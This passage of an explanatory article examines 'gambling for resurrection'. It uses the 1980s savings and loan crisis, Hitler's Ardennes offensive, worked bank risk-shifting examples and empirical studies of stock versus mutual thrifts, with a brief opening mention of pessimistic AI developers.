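# Gambling for resurrection: whether losing leaders, failing banks and pessimistic AI developers take desperate risks

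## What counts as gambling for resurrection

Gambling for resurrection means taking a high-variance action when one expects ruin otherwise. The gambler may be a bank, a company, a government or a single person, and the action is often worse on average than the cautious alternative. Economists applied the idea to insolvent American savings and loan associations in the 1980s, and political scientists later applied it to leaders who are losing wars. It matters for artificial intelligence because some developers of advanced AI think a catastrophe is likely even if they do nothing unusual, and that belief might make a dangerous project look worth trying.

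American Savings & Loan, a California lender that took deposits and made mortgage loans, nearly failed in 1984. Regulators forced out the head of its parent company and brought in William Popejoy, who promised to shrink the firm and rely less on risky fixed-rate loans but did roughly the opposite. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FCA Chairman Strikes a Hopeful Note*, he argued that without the income from such assets the firm would bleed slowly to death from its bad loans. It ended up with $18 billion of mortgage securities, whose price fell whenever interest rates rose. The potential loss on them peaked at $2.6 billion in October 1987. Rates then dropped by more than two percentage points, and within months the potential loss was under $500 million. The paper's *American S&L Ordered to Sell Some Securities* quotes a federal regulator as saying, "We have lucked out."

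In the autumn of 1944 Adolf Hitler planned an attack through the Ardennes, a thinly defended stretch of the Western Front, to capture the port of Antwerp. His field marshals Gerd von Rundstedt and Walter Model doubted that the army could get that far. According to *Ardennes-Alsace*, a US Army history, they proposed a "small solution" near Aachen that suited the forces Germany could raise. Hitler kept to his original plan. HistoryNet reports that he knew it was a desperate gamble but wanted to win the war, not merely prolong it. The attack began on December 16. On Christmas Day American troops nearly destroyed the leading German division a few miles short of the Meuse, still far from Antwerp.

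### Three conditions

An actor gambles for resurrection when it expects ruin on its present course and therefore chooses more variance than it otherwise would.

Ruin here means losing whatever the actor cannot go on without, which is permission to operate for a bank, and office and perhaps life for a leader. Whether an actor is gambling for resurrection depends on whether it believes it faces ruin. A sound bank can be doing so if its managers wrongly think it is doomed, but an insolvent bank cannot be if its managers don't know it is insolvent. Popejoy plainly feared the end of his firm. According to War Room, a US Army War College site, Germany's defeat looked imminent in September 1944, when Hitler told his generals about the offensive.

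To judge whether an actor took on "more variance than it otherwise would", researchers have to compare its choice with what it would otherwise have done. In both cases there is a record of a less risky plan. Popejoy announced one and later abandoned it, and the field marshals proposed one. Usually there is no such record, and researchers have to compare the actor with healthier ones.

Motive is the hardest of the three to establish. According to HistoryNet, Hitler recalled the military theorist Clausewitz's maxim that great daring looks like wisdom to those who are hard pressed. Popejoy said he had no alternative. He had defenders, and he might well have objected to the word "gamble", but the claim that every other course ends in failure is the reasoning that "gambling for resurrection" describes.

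Under this definition, an action can be a gamble for resurrection whether or not it succeeds. American Savings was lucky with interest rates, but its purchases were still a bet. The action also does not have to be worse on average than the alternatives. In *Risky but Rational*, Goemans and Fey (2008) model a wartime leader who chooses among gambles with the same average outcome, and so chooses only how widely the results may spread. They write that a commander can widen the spread by trying a new weapon, or by thinning one part of the front to mass soldiers for a breakthrough elsewhere. Massing soldiers this way makes both a great success and an enemy breakthrough more likely.

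### Why a bad bet can be a good choice

Suppose a manager looks after a fund of exactly $100. Lenders have first claim on $100, and she keeps anything above that, so she gets nothing if she leaves the fund as it is.

She can stake the pot on a fair coin, which would raise it to $150 on heads and cut it to $50 on tails. The expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Here it is half of $150 plus half of $50, or $100, the same as if she does nothing. But the toss raises the variance, the average squared distance of the outcomes from their expected value, from zero to 50², or 2,500. Her own share is $50 on heads and nothing on tails, an average of $25. She gains from the spread alone because her payoff is convex. Starting from $100, an extra $50 in the pot brings her $50, while a loss of $50 costs her nothing.

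Now make the coin a bad one, so that heads adds $40 and tails removes $80. The pot loses $20 on average. Here is how the bad coin looks when the pot starts at $100, and again when it starts at $200:

| Pot at the start | Choice | Manager's average | Lenders' average | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Do nothing | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| $100 | Toss | $20 | $60 | $80 |
| $200 | Do nothing | $100 | $100 | $200 |
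| $200 | Toss | $80 | $100 | $180 |

With $100 in the pot, she tosses the coin. She gains $20 on average and the lenders lose $40, so together they are $20 worse off. With $200 in the pot, she refuses the same bet because the whole expected loss would be hers. She has no taste for risk in either case. She maximises her own average payoff, and her choice changes only because the larger pot puts her further from ruin.

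The American savings and loan crisis suggests how large the total loss can become. At the end of 1982, according to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, 415 institutions with $220 billion in assets were insolvent and still open. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, roughly four times what their insurance fund held. Regulators instead practised forbearance, letting insolvent institutions keep operating, and the crisis eventually cost about $160 billion. The difference cannot all be attributed to gambling, because property markets collapsed in the oil states, some owners stole, and the $25 billion estimate assumes that the institutions' debts exceeded their tangible assets by 10 percent.

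### Where the term comes from

The imagery of death and revival comes from that crisis. Kane (1987), in *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, divided the industry into the living and the living dead, and called the insolvent institutions that stayed open "zombies". The phrase "gambling for resurrection" was in use by 1990. Romer and Weingast (1991), in *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle*, which they had presented the year before, put it in quotation marks and introduced it as an existing description. It is unclear who used it first. The mechanism they described is the same as in the manager's coin toss, but with a public insurer in place of the lenders. The owners of an insolvent institution had little left to lose and would benefit from a large enough win, while further losses would fall on the insurance fund and ultimately the taxpayer. Romer and Weingast thought such gambling might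 be largely responsible for the explosive growth of the problem, and they blamed Congress for making regulators tolerate it.

Akerlof and Paul Romer (1993), in *Looting*, listed "gambling on resurrection" among economists' nicknames for the strategy, along with "heads I win, tails I break even" and "fourth-quarter football". The last refers to a football team so far behind that it throws long passes on nearly every play, since a few more interceptions hardly matter. The journalist Martin Mayer (1988), in *FCA Is a 'Financial Zombie' That Can't Live on Its Own*, had already compared American Savings' parent company to the losing team in that year's Super Bowl.

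Downs and Rocke (1994) brought the phrase from finance into international relations with *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*. In their model, a leader continues a war that well-informed citizens would end, because ending it would mean losing office. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) lists their paper among models of firms in distress. It also found that the average distressed American bank reduced its risk, so the popularity of the phrase is poor evidence for how common the behaviour is.

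### Acts that look similar

A bold actor takes large risks in good times too. Edwin Gray, the chief federal regulator of savings and loans, called Popejoy's predecessor Charles Knapp "an inveterate gambler". If that was right, Knapp's reckless growth was not gambling for resurrection, because he would have pursued it anyway. But Mayer describes Knapp's early buying of high-rate mortgages as a response to the losses that savings and loans were then making on their old low-rate ones. It would be hard to tell from the balance sheet alone whether such risks came from temperament or distress.

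Gambling for resurrection differs from honouring sunk costs. Someone who honours sunk costs carries on because of the money or lives already lost. A gambler for resurrection carries on because of what might still happen, and past losses matter only because they have brought ruin so close. Either motive can keep a failing war going, but leaders' responses to a safe way out should distinguish the two. A leader who fights on only to avoid losing office should accept a peace that guarantees it, while one who cannot bear for soldiers to have died in vain may refuse.

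Overconfidence is harder to separate from gambling for resurrection, partly because it often accompanies desperation. An overconfident actor takes the risk because it misjudges the odds, and would drop the plan if it knew them. Hitler was both desperate and overconfident when he launched the Ardennes offensive. HistoryNet reports that he expected the Allied commander, Dwight Eisenhower, to need at least two days to see how serious the attack was and two or three more to settle a response with Churchill and Roosevelt. Eisenhower ordered two armoured divisions towards the fighting on the first evening. Hitler also thought American soldiers were soft and liable to panic. The offensive meets the definition, but we cannot tell from it how much of the risk he would have accepted had he judged his enemy correctly.

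Akerlof and Romer disagreed with most other economists by distinguishing gambling from fraud. An owner who goes "for broke" hopes that the firm will recover, while a looter intends it to fail. If lax rules let owners pay themselves more than their firm is truly worth, and the government guarantees its debts, they can profit by taking the money and letting the firm default. This requires no gamble, and Akerlof and Romer's model of it contains no uncertainty. The model also applies to solvent firms, whose owners choose bankruptcy even though they had no reason to fear it. As evidence, they pointed to institutions that kept no proper loan records and did not even have borrowers fill in applications. A lender who was betting on those loans would have wanted to know something about the borrowers. When looting was this easy and prosecution this unlikely, they wrote, high-risk strategies were "only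 for the timid". The possibility of looting seriously complicates any attempt to measure gambling by the savings and loan losses.

A declining power that attacks a rising rival also acts out of fear of the future, but the usual explanation doesn't require a preference for risk. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that the rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later, so the declining state fights while its chances are better. The declining state may be choosing the option with the better average outcome. If it picked a riskier plan of attack than its military position called for, because it expected to be finished otherwise, that choice would be a gamble for resurrection within a preventive war.

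Diversionary war, which a leader starts to distract the public from trouble at home, is at most one form of gambling for resurrection, though some accounts treat the two as the same. The term also covers failing banks, and the leader in Downs and Rocke's model fails to end a war already under way. Goemans and Fey describe their model as one of diversionary war, but the case they study is Germany's turn to unrestricted submarine warfare in the winter of 1916–17, more than two years after the fighting began. Some diversionary wars are also not gambles. A popular leader might pick a short fight with a weak neighbour to rally voters, at little risk and with no fear of losing office.

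### Three explanations

Why would the expectation of ruin make anyone want more variance? There are three main answers, and they do not predict the same behaviour.

One motive is that someone else bears the loss, and it disappears when the gamblers risk only their own money. It applies to the manager with her lenders, and it is the standard explanation for banks, where limited liability caps what the owners can lose and deposit insurance covers much of the rest.

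Another reason to gamble is that only survival counts. Imagine someone with $100 of her own who will be ruined unless she has $150 by morning. Keeping the $100 is no better for her than losing it, so she should take any bet that might get her to $150, even if it loses money on average and she bears the whole loss herself. Similarly, Goemans and Fey's leaders care only about staying in office, which depends on the support of the selectorate, the people whose backing a leader needs. They therefore seek risk when the war is likely to end badly for them and avoid it when the outcome looks good. This account also predicts that an actor just above the survival threshold will be cautious.

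The last answer is psychological. According to prospect theory, a description of how people choose under risk, many people who see themselves as losing will accept gambles they would turn down if they were ahead. They may do so even without creditors to exploit or a threshold to reach. Goemans and Fey explicitly avoid this assumption and derive leaders' attitudes to risk from political institutions alone.

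American Savings fits all three explanations. Its deposits were insured, it had to rebuild its capital to satisfy regulators, and its managers faced enormous losses. To tell the explanations apart, we need cases where only some of them apply. For example, an owner who has to cover her firm's debts with her own fortune should stop gambling if she did it because she was risking other people's money, but may well continue if she was trying to survive or could not accept the loss.

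## Limited liability and insured deposits

The shareholders of an indebted company are in much the same position as the manager in the coin-toss example. If the company's assets turn out to be worth less than its debts, limited liability lets them walk away, and the creditors take what there is. Writing V for the value of the assets and D for the debts, at the date when the debts fall due:

owners' payoff = V − D if that is positive, and 0 otherwise

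A call option has the same payoff. Its holder may buy something at a fixed price on a fixed date, and does so only if it is then worth more than that price. Robert Merton (1973), in *On the pricing of corporate debt*, used this similarity to value corporate debt. As he later explained to Mitchell (2004), in *Model Mind*, the shareholders hold a call on the whole firm. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, describe the shareholders as having the right to buy the firm back from its lenders at a price equal to the debt. Like the manager's share of the pot, an option gains value when the value of the asset it covers becomes more variable.

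Lenders bear the extra losses. Merton told Mitchell that anyone who buys risky debt is both lending money and guaranteeing the borrower's assets. The guarantee is a put option, a right to sell at a fixed price. Deposit insurance separates the two roles, so that depositors only lend and a public insurer provides the guarantee. *Bank Capital Adequacy, Deposit Insurance and Security Values, Part I* (1978) shows that, in this setting, if a bank makes its assets riskier without changing their value, its shares become more valuable and the insurer's potential liability grows.

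### A bank with assets of 98

A hypothetical bank has assets of 98 and insured deposits of 100. It can make an investment that adds 32 to its assets with probability 0.2 and subtracts 18 with probability 0.8. If the gamble succeeds, the assets reach 130 and the owners keep 30 after repaying depositors. If it fails, the assets fall to 80 and the insurer pays the remaining 20 owed to depositors. The owners' average payoff is 0.2 × 30, or 6, and the insurer's average loss is 0.8 × 20, or 16. The table also gives the figures for a healthy bank with the same deposits.

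| Assets at the start | Choice | Average assets | Owners' average payoff | Insurer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | No gamble | 98 | 0 | 2 |
| 98 | Gamble | 90 | 6 | 16 |
| 120 | No gamble | 120 | 20 | 0 |
| 120 | Gamble | 112 | 12 | 0 |

The gamble loses 8 on average in both banks. In the weak bank it also moves 14 from the insurer to the owners, so the owners gain 6. Jensen and Meckling showed that, for companies in general, a project that lowers the value of the firm still benefits its owners if it takes more from the creditors than it destroys. The healthy bank's owners refuse the gamble, as the manager did with $200 in the pot, because even a failed gamble leaves assets of 102.

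The owners stop preferring the gamble when assets reach 108, although the bank is already solvent at 100. At 108 they can have 8 for certain or a one-in-five chance of 40, which is worth the same on average. A bank with assets of 104 would therefore take the gamble too. That is risk shifting, but it isn't gambling for resurrection, because this bank would survive if it did nothing. The owners of a bank with assets of 60 would gain nothing from this gamble, since a win would only bring assets to 92. They would need a gamble with a larger possible gain. If the theory is right, the more insolvent a bank is, the larger its bets should be.

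Owners near ruin also have a reason to turn down good investments, a point Jensen and Meckling credit to the economist Stewart Myers. Suppose the owners of the bank with assets of 98 could put 2 of their own money into a project certain to return 2.5 to the bank. The bank would then have 100.5, but it owes depositors 100, so the owners would spend 2 to get 0.5 and should decline. Most of the gain would go to the insurer, which would avoid a loss of 2. The incentives that make owners reckless with the bank's money also make them reluctant to put in their own. A researcher who looked only at whether a distressed firm was investing less could mistake this reluctance for prudence.

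### Why depositors do not object

Without insurance, the depositors would care a great deal about the gamble. If the bank with assets of 98 does nothing, they can expect to get back 98 of their 100. If it gambles, they can expect only 84, because they get 100 with probability 0.2 and 80 with probability 0.8.

Lenders who expect this protect themselves. Jensen and Meckling observe that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in $10,000, and compare such an owner to someone playing poker on borrowed money with only a small stake to lose. If lenders expect the owner to choose the riskier project, they pay less for the debt. The owner then bears the cost of the bad project before undertaking it, and would gain from a believable promise not to undertake it. So in their model creditors who understand the situation are not cheated, although the firm may still lose value. Eugene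 Fama and Merton Miller had thought such conflicts "probably unimportant" in practice, because an investment worth more than it costs usually helps both shareholders and lenders. Jensen and Meckling replied that this was an empirical question. They were surely right, since the worked example shows that owners can gain from a bad project but not how often such projects turn up.

Insured depositors receive 100 whether or not the bank gambles, so they have no reason to study its loans, demand a higher interest rate or take their money out. The insurer could charge for the risk instead, but with a flat premium the owners pay the same amount whatever they choose. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000) find in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* that their results hold for any fixed fee, and note that other economists have designed fees that would reduce the problem.

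Governments insure deposits anyway because uninsured banks are vulnerable to runs. In the model in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 2000), letting people withdraw on demand is useful but makes a run possible. Abolishing the insurance also might not remove the incentive to gamble, if everyone expects a rescue. Hellmann and colleagues repeat a commentator's remark that even countries without official deposit insurance have it in effect.

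### Charter value

In the example so far, the owners of the bank with assets of 98 have had nothing to lose. In practice, a bank that stays open can expect future profits, which it loses if it closes. Charter value, also called franchise value, is what those profits are worth today. According to *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996), its sources include efficiency, protection from competitors and valuable relationships with borrowers.

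Suppose the regulator would leave the bank open if it did not gamble, and staying open is worth 10 to the owners. The gamble has a 0.2 probability of paying them 30 and keeping the bank open, for a total of 40, and otherwise leaves them with nothing. Its average value is 0.2 × 40, or 8, which is less than the 10 they get from caution. The owners therefore decline the gamble, although the bank is insolvent and the insurer would bear all the losses on its assets.

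To find the break-even point, call the charter value C and set the two choices equal:

C = 0.2 × (30 + C)

0.8 × C = 6

C = 7.5

The owners gamble if the charter is worth less than 7.5. The second line has the same form as the "no-gambling condition" in Hellmann and colleagues' model. In that model, a bank behaves prudently as long as its immediate gain from gambling is no larger than the future profits it would lose multiplied by the probability of losing them. In this example, the gain is 6 and the probability is 0.8.

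They use the condition mainly to explain why competition might make banks reckless. When banks compete harder for deposits, they pay more interest and their future profits shrink, until eventually even a solvent bank prefers to gamble. In the model, no insolvent bank stays open, because the regulator inspects every bank at the end of each period and closes any that cannot repay its depositors. The model therefore supports the claim that charter value restrains risk shifting, but it offers little evidence about how banks behave when they stay open after becoming insolvent.

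Charter value can also fall at the same time as the value of a bank's other assets. DeMarzo, Krishnamurthy and Nagel (2024), in *Interest Rate Risk in Banking*, estimate that it falls as interest rates rise, which is also when banks' long-term loans and bonds lose value. If rising rates cut the charter in the example from 10 to 7, caution would be worth 7 and the gamble 7.4, so the owners would gamble.

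### Other restraints

Shareholders seldom run the bank, and managers have more at stake than the value of the shares. Jensen and Meckling point out that managers may avoid risking bankruptcy even when the risk would benefit the owners, if they are paid more than they could earn elsewhere, have skills that only this firm needs or would struggle to find new work. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1997) argue that such caution may offset the owners' appetite for risk. But a manager's job, like a bank's charter value, discourages risk less when it is already in danger. A manager who expects to lose the job unless the bank recovers has a reason to gamble even if the shareholders do not. Reputation can also restrain the firm, because it needs to stay on good terms with lenders to borrow again, as Gilje mentions in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*

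Lenders can write limits, called covenants, into a loan. These commonly restrict dividends and further borrowing, or require the firm to keep enough working capital. Jensen and Meckling write that covenants would have to be "incredibly detailed" to rule out all risk shifting, and that lenders would almost have to manage the firm themselves. Lenders may not need to go that far, because a borrower who breaches a simple financial limit has to negotiate with them. Gilje suggests that this gives banks indirect influence over risks that the contract doesn't mention. Insured depositors do not negotiate with their bank in this way.

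Short-term debt gives lenders another kind of control. A lender who must renew a loan every month can refuse as soon as the borrower starts to gamble, whereas one who has lent for ten years cannot pull out. Uninsured depositors can withdraw even faster. Hellmann and colleagues summarise the research as finding that depositors who can withdraw on demand reduce the problem without eliminating it. The FDIC's *Options for Deposit Insurance Reform* (2023) describes runs as a costly form of discipline, partly because uninsured depositors who get out in time leave the losses to the insurer and others. It suggests requiring banks to issue more long-term debt, whose holders cannot run and so have reason to watch the bank closely. Both kinds of lender can restrain a bank, but at different times. Long-term lenders apply pressure mainly when they set the price of new debt, and short-term lenders when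 they decide whether to renew or withdraw.

Capital requirements make owners fund more of the bank with their own money. In the example, the owners of a solvent bank refuse the gamble whenever their equity and charter value together exceed 8. A bank with assets of 104 has equity of 4, so its owners refuse only if its charter is worth more than 4. Hellmann and colleagues therefore describe charter value as "intangible capital" that can substitute for ordinary capital.

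A capital requirement can therefore backfire. Suppose the bank with assets of 104 has a charter worth 5, so that its equity and charter total 9 and the owners are cautious. The regulator then makes them add 2 of equity, and the yearly cost of tying up this money reduces the charter's value from 5 to 1. The total falls to 7, and the owners gamble. Hellmann and colleagues prove that this happens in their model if banks care enough about the distant future, because the yearly cost of capital matters most to such banks. The researchers would add a ceiling on deposit interest rates, which protects profits directly. They concede that when the United States had such ceilings, banks competed in wasteful ways instead, by giving away toasters and opening branches. Their result depends on equity being expensive for banks. If equity is cheap, requiring more of it makes gambling less attractive.

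The last restraint is early closure. The value of a deposit guarantee "depends crucially" on when the authorities close a troubled bank, according to *Pricing deposit insurance in the UK*, a Bank of England paper that valued the guarantees of eight large British banks. A regulator who closes banks as soon as their assets fall to 100 prevents an insolvent bank from betting repeatedly, but cannot stop the bank with assets of 104 from making a single bet that takes it to 86. And if the owners hear that closure is coming while they can still act, they lose their reason for caution.

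### A model in which weak banks play safe

Varraso (2025), in *Banks' Maturity Choices and the Transmission of Interest-Rate Risk*, builds a model in which these forces compete. Each bank decides how much to borrow and how to divide its money between safe short-term government bonds and long-term assets, which earn more on average but lose value when interest rates rise. Banks cannot raise new equity, and the government only partly insures their debt. If a bank defaults, depositors have a 93 percent chance of getting everything back. Insurance that generous might encourage weak banks to invest heavily in long-term assets.

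In Varraso's calibrated model, banks with little net worth borrow more than strong ones but put a smaller share of their money into long-term assets. One reason is that the insurance is incomplete, so lenders charge a risky bank more, and the charge rises as it buys more long-term assets. The other is that a weak bank values its remaining net worth highly because it cannot sell shares to replace it, and long-term assets lose money just when net worth is scarcest. Varraso concludes that the wish to preserve franchise value outweighs the temptation to gamble.

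The theory alone does not guarantee this result, which depends on the numbers Varraso uses. A bank in the model still ignores what happens in the states where it defaults, which pushes it towards risk, and he says the net effect on its expected payoff is ambiguous. Some of the caution may come from a penalty for default that he makes proportional to a bank's long-term assets, although he argues that the main mechanism works without it. The model also assumes that a bank that defaults disappears immediately, with no regulator to keep it going. "Less risk" here means less interest-rate risk, since weak banks still take on more debt. The model does show that generous insurance and limited liability are not enough to make weak banks gamble.

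### When owners should gamble and when they should not

Whether charter value restrains the owners depends on what the regulator will do, and so far the example has assumed the most favourable case. Return to the bank with assets of 98. Let *s* be the chance that the regulator leaves it open if it does not gamble, and *f* the chance that he leaves it open after a failed gamble. Caution is now worth *s* × C. The gamble is worth 6, plus the charter multiplied by the chance of keeping it, which is 0.2 + 0.8 × *f*. The owners are indifferent when

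C = 6 ÷ (*s* − 0.2 − 0.8 × *f*)

If the figure in brackets is zero or negative, no charter value is large enough to stop them.

| Chance of staying open without gambling | Chance of staying open after a failed gamble | Break-even charter value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 7.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 20 |
| 20% | 0% | None is enough |
| 100% | 50% | 15 |
| 100% | 100% | None is enough |

Certain closure and unlimited forbearance both fail to deter gambling because the owners' conduct has little effect on whether they keep the charter. In the third row they will probably lose it even if they are careful, and in the last row they will keep it however badly they behave. Charter value deters gambling only if the regulator tolerates a weak bank that is cautious and closes one that has gambled and lost, so the regulator must be able to tell them apart.

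The mechanism therefore predicts gambling when owners have little equity left, when they expect to lose the charter anyway or keep it regardless, and when the people who would bear the losses cannot charge for the risk or leave. The bank also needs a bet large enough to make it solvent again, and managers who either share the owners' interests or fear for their own jobs. The mechanism predicts caution when a failed bet would forfeit equity and future profits worth more than the bet, when lenders can raise their price or withdraw in time, or when owners are liable for the whole shortfall. Without limited liability and with no charter at stake, the owners of the bank with assets of 98 would owe 2 if they did nothing and 10 on average if they gambled.

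## Whether failing banks take more risk

American savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, met nearly all of these conditions in the 1980s. Many had no equity left, insured depositors had little reason to leave, and regulators let insolvent thrifts stay open. The thrift crisis is therefore the standard example of gambling for resurrection. But it is hard to use as a test of the theory, because Congress gave thrifts new powers at about the same time, and new owners entered the industry to use those powers during a property boom.

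### The savings and loan crisis

Thrifts traditionally made long-term home loans at fixed interest rates and funded them with deposits. When interest rates soared in the early 1980s, thrifts had to pay savers more than they earned on their old mortgages. According to the FDIC, the industry lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. Its tangible capital, which is net worth without intangible assets such as goodwill, fell to 0.5 percent of total assets. The table gives the FDIC's figures for what followed, counting a thrift as insolvent if it had no tangible capital left. The last column is the estimated cost of each year's failures divided by the assets of the failed thrifts.

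| Year | Insolvent thrifts still open | Their assets | Insurance fund's reserves | Cost of the year's failures | Cost per $100 of failed thrifts' assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 112 | $28.5bn | $6.2bn | $1.9bn | $10 |
| 1982 | 415 | $220.0bn | $6.3bn | $1.5bn | $7 |
| 1983 | 515 | $284.6bn | $6.4bn | $0.4bn | $3 |
| 1984 | 695 | $360.2bn | $5.6bn | $0.9bn | $16 |
| 1985 | 705 | $358.3bn | $4.6bn | $7.4bn | $33 |
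| 1986 | 672 | $343.1bn | −$6.3bn | $9.1bn | $52 |
| 1987 | 672 | $353.8bn | −$13.7bn | $5.7bn | $38 |
| 1988 | 508 | $297.3bn | −$75.0bn | $46.7bn | $48 |

The last column suggests that delay raised the insurer's costs. A failed thrift cost the insurer about $3 for every $100 of assets in 1983, after interest rates had dropped, and $48 in 1988. *Risk-Shifting, Regulation, and Government Assistance* (Sharma and Banerjee, 2019) reports that the thrifts the insurer dealt with in 1988 had already been insolvent for an average of 42 months. The property collapse explains part of the increase, and the insurer, short of money, may also have left its most expensive cases until last. Federal taxpayers eventually paid $132 billion of the total bill.

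Regulators waited partly because the fund could not pay for closures. Many officials also thought the insolvencies were only paper losses that would disappear when interest rates fell. The regulator cut the minimum net worth from 5 percent of insured accounts to 3 percent. It also let a thrift that took over an insolvent one record the shortfall as an asset, called goodwill, and write it off over up to 40 years. At the end of 1984, 695 thrifts were insolvent by the measure in the table, but only 71 were insolvent under the regulator's own accounting rules. The regulator could not act until a thrift was insolvent under those rules.

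Meanwhile, thrifts' assets grew by 56 percent between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, from $686 billion to $1,068 billion, while those of commercial and savings banks grew by about 24 percent. Thrifts attracted deposits by advertising high interest rates nationally and paying brokers to bring in large sums. They put much of this money into things other than home loans. Mortgage loans fell from 78 percent of their assets in 1981 to 56 percent in 1986, and some thrifts bought stakes in casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms. The FDIC thinks high-risk loans to property developers, rather than these more unusual investments, were probably the main cause of failures after 1982.

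Empire Savings, a thrift in Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million in assets in 1981 to more than $300 million in 1983, then failed in March 1984. Empire and other Texas thrifts paid about one percentage point more than commercial banks for large deposits. As more Texas thrifts became insolvent and stayed open, their bidding raised the cost of deposits by an estimated half a percentage point or more for everyone in the state, including sound banks.

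The bidding is some evidence of gambling, since an insured depositor should not need to be paid extra for a thrift's risks, but insolvent thrifts may have had to bid high even if they did not mean to gamble. Elijah Brewer and Thomas Mondschean, whose research the FDIC cites, found that the premium a thrift paid even on fully insured deposits was related to its capital and its exposure to risk. They attributed it to insolvent thrifts bidding for money to gamble with. But the insurance fund was itself insolvent from 1986, and savers may have doubted that it would pay promptly. The FDIC says that once the industry's condition became widely known, insolvent thrifts had to pay more just to keep the deposits they had.

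The comparison of growth rates is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers the whole industry, including healthy thrifts and new ones. Regulators issued nearly 500 new charters between 1980 and 1986. A founder who put in $2 million could build a thrift with $1.3 billion in assets by the end of its first year. That founder may well have been exploiting deposit insurance, but had no failing business to resurrect. To show that insolvency caused the growth, we would need evidence that insolvent thrifts grew faster than solvent ones with the same powers.

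Mutual savings banks offer a more useful comparison. High interest rates hurt them too, but their insurer, the FDIC, had the money to close the worst of them. It let others stay open but restricted their growth. Some later failed because of poor investments, but at a far lower cost. This suggests that forbearance is much more dangerous when the regulator also lets weak institutions expand. The thrift regulator limited growth, especially at thrifts short of capital, only after Empire failed. The industry's growth then fell from nearly 20 percent in 1984 to less than 10 percent in 1985.

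### Thrifts with and without shareholders

Only some thrifts had shareholders, so researchers can examine the owners' incentive separately. A mutual thrift belongs, at least nominally, to its depositors, who cannot sell their stake and seldom vote. No outsider can buy up shares and replace the managers, who gain little from large profits and could lose a comfortable job if the thrift fails. Stock thrifts, which shareholders own, had the same deposit insurance. If limited liability makes shareholders want more risk, stock thrifts should have taken more of it.

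Benjamin Esty (1997) found that stock thrifts were riskier than mutual thrifts in 1982–88, and that mutuals that converted to stock ownership changed their assets in ways that increased risk. The conversions are the more persuasive evidence because they allow a comparison of the same institution before and after it acquired shareholders. But they were not an experiment, since a board that already wanted to expand into riskier business had a reason to convert, and regulators encouraged weak thrifts to convert because it brought in capital.

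Sharma and Banerjee used a change in policy instead. Until 1989, the thrift insurer could give a failed institution money and leave it open. In February of that year, President George H. W. Bush announced that a new agency would take over and could only sell or liquidate failed thrifts. Shareholders now stood to lose everything in a failure, whereas a mutual's depositors would get their insured money back under either policy. The researchers followed 1,015 thrifts from 1987 to 1990. For each type of asset, they measured how much its yearly change shifted after the announcement at stock thrifts, then subtracted the shift at mutuals to remove anything that affected both kinds of thrift equally.

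After the announcement, stock thrifts moved towards securities, which are relatively safe and easy to sell, and away from loans on apartment buildings. If the old policy had continued, the stock thrifts in the sample would have lent an estimated $2.14 billion more and held $4.5 billion less in securities. All the thrifts in the sample, including mutuals, had about $114 billion in assets. The average thrift's securities were shrinking by about 4.5 percentage points of assets a year after 1989, so the move towards securities may only mean that stock thrifts reduced theirs more slowly.

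However, stock thrifts also increased their construction and land loans relative to mutuals, and these were among the riskiest loans a thrift could make. Sharma judges in *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard* that the move into securities outweighed this increase. The 1989 reforms also imposed stricter capital requirements and banned thrifts from holding junk bonds. Mutuals tend to hold more capital, so the new requirements may have constrained stock thrifts more, and comparing the two groups would not remove that effect.

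Sharma and Banerjee also compared thrifts by their risk of failure, which bears more directly on gambling for resurrection. They used long-run averages of size, profit, capital and other measures to estimate which thrifts were at high risk. After the announcement, the yearly change in securities as a share of assets rose by 5.2 percentage points more at high-risk thrifts than at low-risk ones. That fits the idea that the prospect of a rescue had been encouraging weak thrifts to take risks.

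The results for capital fit the desperation explanation less well. If desperation were driving the risk-taking, the stock thrifts with the least capital should have added the most high-risk loans. Before 1989 the estimate points slightly in the opposite direction, though it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. After 1989 the better-capitalised stock thrifts added more. However, the sample leaves out every thrift that failed before 1989, and so excludes those most likely to gamble. The remaining thrifts had average capital of about 7 percent of assets, so most were probably nowhere near ruin.

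*Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* (Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger, 2025) finds the same difference between stock and mutual thrifts in another crisis. It follows 1,160 thrifts with less than $10 billion in assets from the end of 2006. By the end of 2013, 11.5 percent of the stock thrifts had failed, compared with 2.3 percent of the mutuals. Part of the gap remains after controlling for capital, earnings, types of loan and the local economy. In the paper's model, a thrift with average characteristics has about a 2.5 percent chance of failure, and treating every mutual as a stock thrift adds 1.9 percentage points.

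As the risks built up between 2001 and 2006, the share of assets in construction and land loans rose about 1.8 percentage points less at mutuals than at stock thrifts. Mutuals also grew more slowly and were less likely to use deposits from brokers. Their profits looked safer relative to their capital, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for thrifts that had disappeared from the sample, mostly through takeovers.

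These risks were not gambles for resurrection. In 2001 thrifts were doing little construction lending and looked fairly safe, so their owners had no reason to expect ruin. The study does support the claim that thrifts with shareholders take more risk, even in good times. It is less clear that the shareholders are responsible. Sixty-seven of the mutuals had sold a minority stake to outside investors, and only one of them failed. Perhaps mutuals take less risk because their managers are secure in their jobs and want to remain so.

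### Gambling or looting

Stock thrifts should also have been riskier if their owners were looting them, because looting requires an owner who can take money out. Akerlof and Romer's looter, unlike a gambler, expects the firm to fail. William Black, a former thrift regulator, also emphasized fraud by the people in control. The FDIC cites examples he collected of owners who reported high income from construction loans while "milking the institution of cash" through dividends and large salaries.

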